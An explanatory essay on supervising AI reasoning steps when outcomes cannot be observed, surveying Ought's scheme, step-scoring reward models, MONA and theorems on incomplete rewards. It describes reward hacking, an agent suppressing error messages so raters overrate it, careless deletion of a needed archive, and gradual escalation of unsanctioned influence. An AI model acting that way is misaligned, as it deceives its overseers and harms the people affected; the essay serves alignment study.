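# Supervising an AI's reasoning instead of its outcomes when consequences cannot be observed

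## What it means to supervise reasoning instead of outcomes

Process-based supervision trains an AI system on a supervisor's judgments of the steps it takes. The usual alternative, outcome-based supervision, trains the system on a measure of the final result, whatever steps produced it. Researchers have proposed judging the steps when the consequences of the work arrive too late to train on, or fall on people the trainer never hears from. They disagree about whether this deals with unseen consequences or just moves the problem into steps that nobody examines. Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same name for three quite different training schemes.

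### Rewards, policies and a missing archive

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the *agent*, learns by trying things and receiving scores. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does next from what it has seen so far. In a language model, the numerical weights of a neural network encode this rule. The introductory text *AI Safety 101* describes a *reward* as a number that rates how good or bad the current state of the world is. Training adjusts the policy so that whatever tends to come before high reward happens more often.

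How long before matters a good deal. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward it earns at once and also with the rewards that follow. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the first action gets credit for

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The number of later steps whose rewards can reinforce the present one is the *optimization horizon*. A *step* is any unit of reasoning or action that somebody judges on its own, such as a line of a proof, a command or an email.

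Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its cloud storage bill. The agent reads the usage logs, deletes files that look idle and reports the saving. One of the files was an archive that another team will need in nine months. At the end of the month, the trainer has the bill and the *transcript*, the record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Neither shows the harm to the other team, which hasn't needed the archive yet. This harm is an *unobserved consequence*, a real effect of an action that appears in neither the transcript nor the outcome measure.

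If the reward is the saving, this run scores well, and training makes everything in it more likely. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO, a common method for training language models on outcomes, gives every decision in a run the same credit. GRPO would therefore reinforce the careless deletion as much as the sensible reading of the logs.

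The deletion also fits the usual definition of *reward hacking*. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term for cases where an agent gets high reward in a way its designer would not want if they understood it. Its everyday example is a chatbot that learns from human ratings to tell users what they want to hear. The definition does not require bad intent, and the storage agent may not have known that the archive mattered. A supervisor who looked at the deletion before it ran could at least have asked whose archive it was.

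### Where the idea comes from

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how a human overseer with plenty of time to think would rate each available action. It then takes the action with the best expected rating, rather than pursuing a goal in the world.

*Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) restates the proposal in a way that shows its appeal. (IDA is Christiano's suggested method for building these agents, which Byrnes doubts would work.) An agent that tries to maximize the rating it will eventually receive has a reason to deceive the rater, since a deceived rater gives high marks. That reason disappears if the agent goes by the rater's present opinion of each plan, because she currently disapproves of the plan to deceive her. Byrnes considers two problems open. No person can inspect the enormous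 number of plans a capable system would consider, so the system needs a learned imitation of the person, which may judge plans differently than she would. The supervisor also has no useful opinion of an idea she does not understand.

The later schemes developed from this proposal in different ways. Ought, the organization that proposed the earliest one, credited its ideas mainly to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Uesato was also first author of a 2022 paper on step-by-step feedback. Farquhar and colleagues describe approval-directed agents as a conceptual target similar to their own. They also cite Knox and Stone, who in 2012 trained agents on human feedback without looking ahead to later rewards, though not to address reward hacking. Step scoring also has roots in 1999 work by Ng and colleagues on adding intermediate rewards to reinforcement learning.

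### Ought's subtasks

In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for the research organization Ought, defined process-based systems as ones that people build out of subtasks they can understand. A supervisor checks the reasoning in each subtask directly. Their model is ordinary engineering, in which, for example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan, even though they had no record of near-identical telescopes to go by.

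On this account, the hard part is splitting a long task into short ones that each make sense alone. Once someone has done that, people can supply examples and feedback for every short task. The system can also take over the splitting, since people can supervise that too.

A system with separate parts can still be outcome-based. Ought's example is MuZero, a game-playing program with three neural networks: one turns observations into an internal state, another predicts how a move changes that state, and the third estimates how good the position is and which move to play. Training adjusts all three networks together for reward, so the one that supposedly models the game need not contain anything a person would recognize as a model. Ought therefore classifies MuZero as outcome-based.

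Ought's approach might split the storage job into subtasks such as listing the files that nobody has opened for a year, finding each file's owner, checking the rules on how long to keep records, and estimating what it would cost to recreate each file. A supervisor would train and check each subtask separately. This might save the archive, but only if someone thinks to include a subtask for finding out who might need the file later.

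Ought's scheme does not require anyone to observe outcomes. This appeals to Ought mainly because it wants help with questions whose answers take decades to emerge, and because it wants to avoid outcome measures that a system could game. Ought also wants to limit hidden thinking by restricting how much computation happens inside any one opaque component and how much unreadable information passes between components, so that people know better what each component is doing.

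In practice, Ought expects most systems to fall between purely process-based and purely outcome-based. It concedes that a neural network is always outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts its inner layers to whatever improves the whole network's performance. One of Ought's intermediate examples is a business advisor that considers only decisions a person finds sensible beforehand, then chooses among them by predicted long-term results. A storage agent could work the same way, choosing among sensible options by predicted savings.

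### Step scoring

Many machine-learning papers use "process supervision" in a narrower sense. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* distinguishes outcome supervision, which gives feedback on a final result, from process supervision, which gives feedback on each step in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. Either a person or a *process reward model*, a model that has learned to score steps, marks each line of a solution to a math problem. The purpose is to make feedback more precise. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that if only the final answer earns reward, a solution with an error in the middle is still rewarded when its answer happens to be right.

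The scores then go into ordinary reinforcement learning, which still credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on language-model agents, states formally that cumulative value, not the score of any single step, determines which behavior is best under step rewards. For example, suppose the storage agent works in two steps. First it writes a rule for which files count as idle, and a reviewer scores the rule. Then it deletes the files that fit the rule and earns a reward that grows with the saving. The numbers are invented, and γ is 1 for simplicity.

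| Rule for an idle file | Reviewer's score for the rule | Reward for the deletion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has opened it in three years, and its owner agrees to the deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Nobody has opened it in ninety days | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The reviewer prefers the strict rule, but training still reinforces the loose one because it leads to a bigger saving. If the loose rule also covers the archive, this is a small case of *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two steps must work together to get the high reward.

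The same paper also shows that this literature treats outcomes differently, as the standard for judging step rewards. It examines when step rewards preserve the actions that maximize the final outcome, and concludes that they must not rank an action with a worse outcome above the best one. That is a sensible standard for a math problem, where everyone wants the right answer. But the storage agent's measured outcome is the saving, so step rewards that protected the archive and reduced the saving would fail it.

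Step scoring does not strictly need outcomes, since a person can mark a line of a proof without knowing where it leads. But it does not exclude them, and researchers often combine the two. Yang and colleagues designed their method to reconcile step-level supervision with credit from results. Step scoring also does not limit hidden thinking, because it scores only what the model writes down, not the computation behind it.

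### Karnofsky's scheme and MONA

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the term differently. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) imagines a company on the verge of building extremely powerful AI and goes through safety measures it could take. One is to ask the AI for plans that look good to people, and to reward it based on whether they approve of the plan, rarely or never on how the plan works out. The AI then has far less to gain from tampering with the world unnoticed, because to raise its reward it would have to influence one fairly simple event, a person reading a plan and approving it. Karnofsky classes such systems as limited, meaning they are less useful and less dangerous than the most capable AI.

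This is easy to mistake for Ought's scheme. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes (2023) reports that it took him many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to realize he had misunderstood Karnofsky's version. He had pictured an AI whose job is to find a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor in some cars. The AI thinks for a while and prints a step, such as listing the known technical approaches and their parts costs, then thinks again and prints a narrower step. Now and then someone rates a printout. As he first understood the scheme, the printouts were supposed to let people see what the AI is doing. He objected that each printout is itself the outcome of a stretch of thinking that nobody can see, so the word "process" looked to him like "almost a shell game". He concluded that the scheme must depend on some unstated cap on the thinking between printouts.

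Byrnes writes that this may well be right for Ought but is wrong for Karnofsky. Karnofsky's scheme allows the AI to brainstorm for five hours, with no human able to follow any of it, and then propose to send an email, provided it has no internet access or contact with people while brainstorming.

In Byrnes's reconstruction, the AI thinks inside a box, where it can use a saved copy of the internet but cannot send anything out. Its thinking ends in a proposal, such as a command to run on a server. For a small fraction of proposals, an auditor pauses everything and rates the proposal before anyone carries it out. That rating is the only training signal, and it changes only the thinking that led from the previous proposal to this one. Unaudited proposals go ahead, so the AI does act on the real world, but later ratings never change the thinking that led to those actions.

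Byrnes is concerned that an AI's misbehavior could escalate gradually. The AI does something slightly improper, such as gaining a little influence it was never supposed to have, and does better at its task as a result. Training reinforces the behavior, and the AI goes further next time, with nobody noticing at any stage. Under the scheme, real-world success does not determine which behavior training reinforces.

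Farquhar and colleagues later made the idea into a precise method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Byrnes added a note to his post in January 2025 saying that the idea now also goes by this name. *Myopic optimization* means that only a step's own reward can reinforce it. *Approval* is the supervisor's forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what it led to. MONA uses the step-level rewards from Uesato's 2022 paper, but it limits rewards for outcomes and keeps information about outcomes out of the step rewards. In the example of the two storage rules, MONA trains the choice of rule on the reviewer's score alone, and the strict rule scores higher, 0.9 to 0.7.

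The word "step" means different things in the schemes. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so five hours of uninterrupted thought can be one step. A step scorer might divide a single page of algebra into thirty steps.

Neither step scoring nor Karnofsky's scheme limits hidden thinking, and only Karnofsky's keeps outcomes out of training. Confusing the schemes leads to misplaced confidence. Someone who mistakes Karnofsky's scheme for Ought's will expect to follow how the storage agent chose its files, but the supervisor may see only a deletion list and whatever justification the agent attached. Someone who mistakes step scoring for Karnofsky's scheme will wrongly assume that the size of the saving cannot influence the choice of rule. Even when Karnofsky's scheme is correctly in place, a supervisor who, like the agent,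 wrongly thinks the archive is useless will approve the deletion, and training will reinforce it.

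## Why rewarding visible results fails when some effects go unseen

The storage agent deleted an archive because its reward included the monthly saving and nothing about the archive. Two theoretical results suggest that incomplete rewards can do harm whatever they leave out, and that human raters don't fix this if they see only part of what happened. The problem may therefore be more general than one designer's oversight.

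### Rewards that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimizing an incomplete goal becomes counterproductive. They describe the world by L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. Her utility U increases with each attribute. The machine that works for her has a reward that increases with each of J attributes, where J is smaller than L, and doesn't depend on the others.

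Resources are limited, so the model has a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C rises with every attribute. Once the world reaches this limit, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The paper's first theorem is that if optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Suppose access to old archives is an omitted attribute and is still above its floor. Then the machine could reduce access slightly, which would free some of the shared resource, and use that resource to increase the saving. This would raise the reward, so the machine had not finished optimizing. The proof doesn't depend on the machine's algorithm or on its having any information about what archives are for.

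An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note. If someone can restore the archive from tape in an afternoon, the floor is not very low. Their second theorem gives the conditions for guaranteed harm:

- For every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u.
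- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete reward eventually brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, a machine can maximize at least one incomplete reward while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility (U) it adds per unit of the limited resource (C) it uses up, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). Compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if each additional unit of any attribute uses up at least some fixed minimum of the resource.

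Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. The table shows how this can happen, using invented starting values and a floor of zero.

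| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Someone watching only the reward would see steady progress throughout. The first half of that progress was real, and the theorem concerns what happens when optimization continues indefinitely. It also applies only to attributes that compete with the rewarded ones. The archive competes with the saving because it takes up space, but an omitted attribute that takes no resources to preserve would not face this pressure. The model does not assume that the reward measures final results, so whether the theorem also applies to step scores is a separate question.

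Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the machine to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in reward is a gain in utility, though they concede that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The second is for the person to revise the reward at regular intervals. If the machine doesn't waste resources, she can guarantee some improvement by rewarding the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, then revising her choice before the world has changed much. But in this model she sees the complete state of the world at each revision. With the archive, she would have to know this month what another team will need in nine months.

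### Raters who see only part of what happened

A human rater can weigh anything she cares about without listing it in advance, but only if she can see or infer it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback when raters see only some of what they care about. In this method, people compare pairs of runs, developers fit a reward function to those choices, and the agent trains on that function.

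In their model, a run has a true worth, G. The rater sees only an observation of the run, such as a log, and forms a belief about which runs could have produced it. Her estimate of the run's worth, G_obs, is the average worth of those possible runs, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If the training method assumes she sees everything, it learns G_obs instead of G, and the agent learns to produce runs that look good to her.

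She can overestimate a run, by G_obs − G, or underestimate it, by G − G_obs. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* occurs when a policy increases the rater's average overestimation and looks better to her than the reference policy does.
- *Overjustification* occurs when a policy decreases her average underestimation but is truly worth less than the reference policy.

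Deception here means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, with or without intent to deceive. Overjustification is less intuitive, because it leaves the rater better informed. The paper gives the example of a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The main theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. It applies when no policy is both truly best and best-looking to the rater. The best-looking policy must then show at least one of the two failures relative to the truly best one. By definition, apparent worth minus true worth equals, on average, overestimation minus underestimation. Going from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent worth and lowers true worth, so either overestimation goes up or underestimation goes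 down.

One of their worked examples, about an agent that installs software and can discard the error messages, also applies to the storage agent with the same numbers. Suppose the agent removes duplicate files, which is worth 1. It can stop there or also move old files to cheaper storage, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it corrupts the files. A successful move always leaves a message in the log, but the agent can suppress the message about a failed one. If the move fails, suppressing the message subtracts another 1 because nobody knows to restore the files.

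If a move is missing from the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped early or hid a failure. The table compares two cases. In the first, moves work half the time, and the rater thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. In the second, moves work a tenth of the time, and the rater thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely.

| What the agent does | True worth (50% suspicion) | Apparent worth (50% suspicion) | True worth (90% suspicion) | Apparent worth (90% suspicion) |
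|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the duplicates | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Moves files and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Moves files and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the less suspicious rater, training favors suppressing errors, although logging them is actually better. She values a logged failure at −4. When the log is silent, she thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5), which averages −2. The agent is therefore rewarded more for suppressing errors, which is deceptive inflation. This happens whenever the probability she assigns to a hidden failure, given a silent log, is below 5/(5 + r), where r is how much worse a hidden failure is than a logged one. Here r is 1, so even a rater who is 80% sure that silence means concealment would train the agent to conceal.

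Making the rater more suspicious does not necessarily help. The right choice is then to stop after the duplicates, but a silent log now looks very bad to the rater, so training favors a reckless move with complete logs. This failure is called overjustification.

Lang and colleagues checked their predictions by simulating training with a synthetic rater. In the software version of this example, the agent's behavior switched exactly where the formula predicted. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how often it matters in practice. Their analysis assumes that people compute expected values over whole histories. They admit that people don't really do this, but they regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

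They also tried correcting for the rater's blind spot by telling the training method exactly what she believes when she sees each log. The corrected method found the best policy in three of four test cases, though the authors attribute one of these to luck. It still learned to suppress errors in the 50% case above. When a move succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had turned off error messages, so the method cannot infer from the rater's choices, however many it collects, how much she values one kind of success over the other.

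Lang and colleagues mention one exception, a rater who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about how the environment responds to it. Her ratings would be correct on average even if she observed nothing. They rightly call this unrealistic, but process-based supervision relies on a more modest version of it, a supervisor who understands the steps well enough to judge them without seeing the results.

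### Ought's argument

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues for supervising an AI's reasoning, starting from the premise that outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to get for many of the tasks where help would be most valuable. Its examples include forecasting over decades (for instance, the long-term consequences of vaccines), government policy, institutional planning and AI alignment research. Outcome data is much easier to get for keeping people watching videos, persuading them in short conversations, or developing new toxic molecules. Ought worries that AI trained on outcomes will become good at these tasks well before the more valuable ones.

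The next premise is that AI systems will eventually game whatever outcome measures people have. Nobody can write down an objective like "don't cause side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers use proxies that don't fully separate what is good from what only seems good. Ought expects a capable enough system to eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easier way to get a high score.

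The two theorems give this premise qualified support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system can ruin what its reward omits without tampering with any sensor, but only if optimization goes far enough and the omitted things compete with the rewarded ones. Lang and colleagues show that training can favor concealment at ordinary levels of trust. Neither result establishes that a system will corrupt institutions, which would depend on its capabilities and what else its developers do.

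Ought's last premise is that people can supervise steps they understand without outcome data or outcome measures. If they understand the role of each component and have good arguments that it will fill that role, they may be able to trust the whole system without waiting to see what it does. Ought says only that this "may" avoid the failure. The premise assumes that the supervisor knows how the steps lead to consequences. If she doesn't, she can confirm that the agent followed the steps, but this gives her little reason to think they were the right ones.

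### Knowing where the steps lead

The James Webb Space Telescope is a favorable case for Ought, since its engineers understood the parts and the plan. But that understanding came partly from people having built and tested many hinges, motors and mirrors and seen which ones failed. Engineers therefore had evidence from outcomes for the parts, though not for the whole telescope. Relying on that evidence works if the parts behave in the telescope as they did in testing, and if engineers can predict how they interact.

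Ought's other main example, a scientific literature review, fits the premise less well. To find out whether iron supplements would help you, you might:

1. Clarify the question, including what benefit you hope for.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Check whether each study is relevant, whether it is a randomized trial or an analysis of several trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
4. Discard the studies that fail any check.
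5. Combine whatever remains into an answer, or relax the question and search again if nothing does.

Ought calls this "far from a great process". Still, a supervisor can check every step, and there are good reasons for each. Those reasons partly depend on past outcomes, since researchers prefer randomized trials after seeing other kinds of study mislead them. The studies also consist of outcome data that other people collected. Suppose iron had a harmful effect that appeared after ten years, and every trial stopped after twelve weeks. An AI could carry out the review perfectly, and a supervisor could approve each step, but the answer would still omit the harm. Even if she thought to ask how long the trials lasted, she would learn only that nobody knows whether iron causes harm later.

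Ought's argument has a tension because people learn which steps work largely by seeing results. The tasks with the least outcome data will therefore often be the ones where people know least about which steps to approve. The telescope doesn't have this problem because it breaks down into parts with long track records. A thirty-year forecast of a policy's effects may break down into steps that all seem sensible, but with no comparable record of whether such steps lead to accurate forecasts.

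Ouchi's 1979 management theory paper, *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, classifies work by whether managers understand how it produces results and whether they can measure those results. Managers of a tin-can plant understand the process perfectly, so they can tell that it is making proper cans by watching the workers and machines, without inspecting any cans. Nobody can write rules for being a good fashion buyer, but a boutique can measure each buyer's sales and markdowns. The Apollo moon program allowed both kinds of control, and Ouchi argues for watching every step there because a single failure would do too much damage. Neither kind works in a corporate research laboratory, because nobody can specify the behavior that leads to a breakthrough and a discovery's value may take fifty years to become clear. Such organizations instead select people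 who already share the right values and use rituals to reinforce those values. Process supervision is thus the natural choice when managers understand the process but can't measure the output, as in the tin-can plant. Much of Ought's list, alignment research in particular, looks more like the laboratory.

### Objections from Ought's readers

A commenter on Ought's post raised a similar worry, writing that we don't have the right processes for AI systems to follow and that fixing a process in advance could limit a system's creativity. Ought's proposal partly answers the complaint about creativity because it lets the system choose how to split up a task, but someone must still judge whether the split is good.

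Another of Ivan Vendrov's objections concerns which kind of system would prevail. Ought had suggested that process-based systems might keep themselves that way, because an evaluator inside the system would reject any change that blurred the roles of its components. Vendrov asked why the people running the system would include such a rule when they would be under strong pressure to train the whole thing for results. He thought reuse was a more plausible advantage, because a company building a robot arm could buy a general-purpose vision component more cheaply than it could train an entire system from scratch. Ought already concedes much of this in its post, granting that training the whole system together almost always improves any single metric and that, in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones.

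Vendrov's other objection is to the central claim. He doubted that complex process-based systems are easier to understand. He thought that if he knew what outcome a machine-learning system was optimized for, and in what environment, he could probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He also thought it would be easier to automatically generate inputs that expose the machine-learning system's weaknesses. It might therefore be better to spend scarce human attention on specifying the outcome than on specifying and improving a complicated process.

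Adding omitted effects to the reward is reasonable when people can identify and measure them. If a company realizes that its storage agent is slowing down other teams' work, it can add their delays to the reward. It can't do the same for the deleted archive, because there is no delay to measure at the end of the month. It could require the agent to ask other teams before deleting anything, so that they can object in time. But someone would first have to suspect that a file nobody has opened lately might matter to a team that doesn't own it.

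## Reward models that score each step

A supervisor would have to ask who else might need the file for every deletion in every training run, which soon gets expensive. Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgments of individual steps and train a process reward model on them to supply the rest. The best evidence on how well these models work comes from mathematics, where researchers can check whether the answer was right.

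### Building a scorer

A language model, the *generator*, writes several solutions to each problem, one step per line. People or other models then label the steps, usually by finding the first mistake. Many projects leave the steps after that mistake unlabeled, because it is unclear how to label a sound calculation that starts from a wrong number. Developers train a second language model, the *scorer*, to predict the labels. After each step, the scorer outputs a probability that the step is correct.

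Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write out the usual training objective. Let pₜ be the scorer's probability that step t is correct. If the first mistake in a solution is at step j, training tries to maximize

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pⱼ₋₁ + log(1 − pⱼ)

The scorer does best when it gives high probabilities to the steps before the mistake and a low probability to the mistake. If the solution has no mistake, the last term disappears and the sum covers every step.

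To compare solutions, developers have to turn the step scores into a single number, and their choice of rule can reverse the verdict. Suppose a company keeps 600 files of 2 gigabytes each, pays 5 cents per gigabyte a month, and deletes a quarter of the files. What is the new monthly bill? Here is a flawed solution with invented scores:

1. The files take up 600 × 2 = 1,200 gigabytes. (0.95)
2. A quarter of 600 is 200, so 400 files remain. (0.30)
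3. The remaining files take up 400 × 2 = 800 gigabytes. (0.90)
4. The bill is 800 × $0.05 = $40. (0.95)

The right answer is $45. The table shows what happens if the developer accepts any solution that scores above 0.5.

| Rule | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.95 | Accept |
| Average | 0.78 | Accept |
| Minimum | 0.30 | Reject |
| Product | 0.24 | Reject |

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scorer has learned to predict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's correctness from labels for its *value*, the chance that a solution containing that step will reach the right answer. If the scores are forecasts of success, the last one is a natural choice because it is based on the whole solution. If each score covers only its own step, the last one leaves out all the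 earlier steps, so the minimum or the product makes more sense.

The product penalizes length. A flawless eight-step solution that scores 0.9 at every step has a product of 0.43, so it fails. The average can be raised by padding. Adding six trivial steps that score 0.95 each would raise the flawed solution's average from 0.78 to 0.88 without fixing the flaw.

Developers can use the trained scorer for *reranking*, in which the generator writes many solutions to a new problem and the scorer picks one. They can also train the generator with the score as a reward. Reranking is less demanding, because the scorer only has to choose among solutions the generator would have written anyway. Training moves the generator toward whatever scores well, including kinds of text that were absent from the scorer's own training.

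### Right answers reached by wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

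They measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems the model answers incorrectly. *Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. Trace error matters for safety because checking answers automatically can't detect it.

One of their math problems asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. A model trained only on final answers gave the correct answer, 12, but wrote in its reasoning that "there are 2 days in a day".

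In the table, each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and then selected one. "Imitation" means training on the human-written solutions that come with the problems.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
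| Imitation | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on an outcome-trained scorer | The same scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on a step-trained scorer | The same scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The model trained on final answers got almost as many answers right as the model trained to imitate written solutions. It needed far less human input, because a final answer is one to four tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), while a written solution is hundreds. But it made many more mistakes in its reasoning.

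The trace error rates are rough estimates because they come from 200 problems per system and the raters often disagreed. If both raters must agree that a step is wrong, the first two rows become 7.9% and 4.8%. If one rater is enough, they become 31.7% and 18.0%. Training on final answers looks worse by either standard. The difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is too small to be meaningful.

The scorer trained only on outcomes did as well as the one trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues had trained it to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer, so it learns to check steps even when trained only on outcomes. They warn that this may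 not happen outside mathematics.

This early step-trained scorer also depended on outcomes. Human annotators labeled only 1,560 solutions for it, so the researchers started its training from the outcome-trained scorer's weights. The annotators also judged steps with a reference solution in front of them. They had to count a step as a major mistake if it was false, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution.

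### 800,000 step labels

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels. The OpenAI team used GPT-4 and the MATH dataset, which is much harder than GSM8K. Paid labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

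For each of 500 test problems, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions and a scorer picked one. The step-trained scorer picked a solution with the right final answer 78.2% of the time. It beat both majority voting and an outcome-trained scorer, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent science exams and mathematics contests, with 100 solutions per question, it got 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for majority voting. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, but taking the minimum did nearly as well on the 500 problems, at 77.6%. The choice of rule therefore matters less for reranking than the four-step example might suggest.

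The two scorers had trained on different solutions, so this comparison wasn't entirely fair. The researchers then trained smaller scorers on the same solutions, varying only the labels. Their large step-trained scorer supplied these labels in place of humans. Step labels did better at every quantity of data. A few step labels performed about as well as many outcome labels, and the researchers think this explains why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference between the two kinds of label.

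Lightman and colleagues describe their result as a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. It was better at picking solutions, but they deliberately left the generator unchanged, so the study doesn't show what would happen to a policy trained on these scores. The scorer also made mistakes. In one problem, two people exchange colored balls at random, and the scorer failed to flag a solution that counted five ways for their bags to end up the same when there are ten.

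Known answers helped here too. The labelers could see the correct final answer, though not a worked solution. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the scorer had to be wrong about at least one step in each. This strategy only works on tasks with known answers, and in the small-scale experiments a version of it made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

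The 78.2% is now mainly of historical interest. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that its baseline, an open 7-billion-parameter model trained by fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning on final answers, solved 83.7% of the same 500 problems in a single attempt. According to Liu and colleagues, step scorers still tend to be better than outcome scorers at choosing among solutions to multi-step problems. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better and step scorers can lead to severe reward hacking.

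### Where the labels come from

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to produce them automatically. The most common is the *rollout*. To label a step, a model finishes the solution from that point several times, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. *Athena* (2025) describes two versions of the label:

- The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer.
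- The hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

If two of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

Either way, the label measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is right. In the storage problem, a strong model might notice that a quarter of 600 is 150 and recover, so the wrong step would get a good label. A weak model might follow a correct step with bad arithmetic, which would give that step a bad label. The remark about two days in a day would probably get a good label, since it came just before the right answer.

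This problem also occurs in practice. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that rollout labels correlated poorly with human ones, no matter how many completions it sampled or how capable the model was. *SCAN* (2025) points out that rollouts also take a lot of computing power. *Athena* tries to reduce the noise by keeping only labels on which a weak and a strong model agree.

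Other methods avoid some of this work but still need outcomes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards directly from labels on final answers. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to evaluate each step, but also gets its step labels from verified final answers.

Rollout labels are therefore a form of outcome supervision, because they use information about the result to score the steps that led to it. They are useful when someone can check the result, but not when the steps are being supervised because nobody can.

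After the storage agent writes its ninety-day rule for idle files, a developer could replay the rest of the job eight times and check the monthly bill after each replay. Nearly every replay would save a lot of money, so the rule would get an excellent label, and the scorer would learn to favor rules like it. The label would still measure only the savings, and the other team's need for the archive wouldn't show up in any of the replays.

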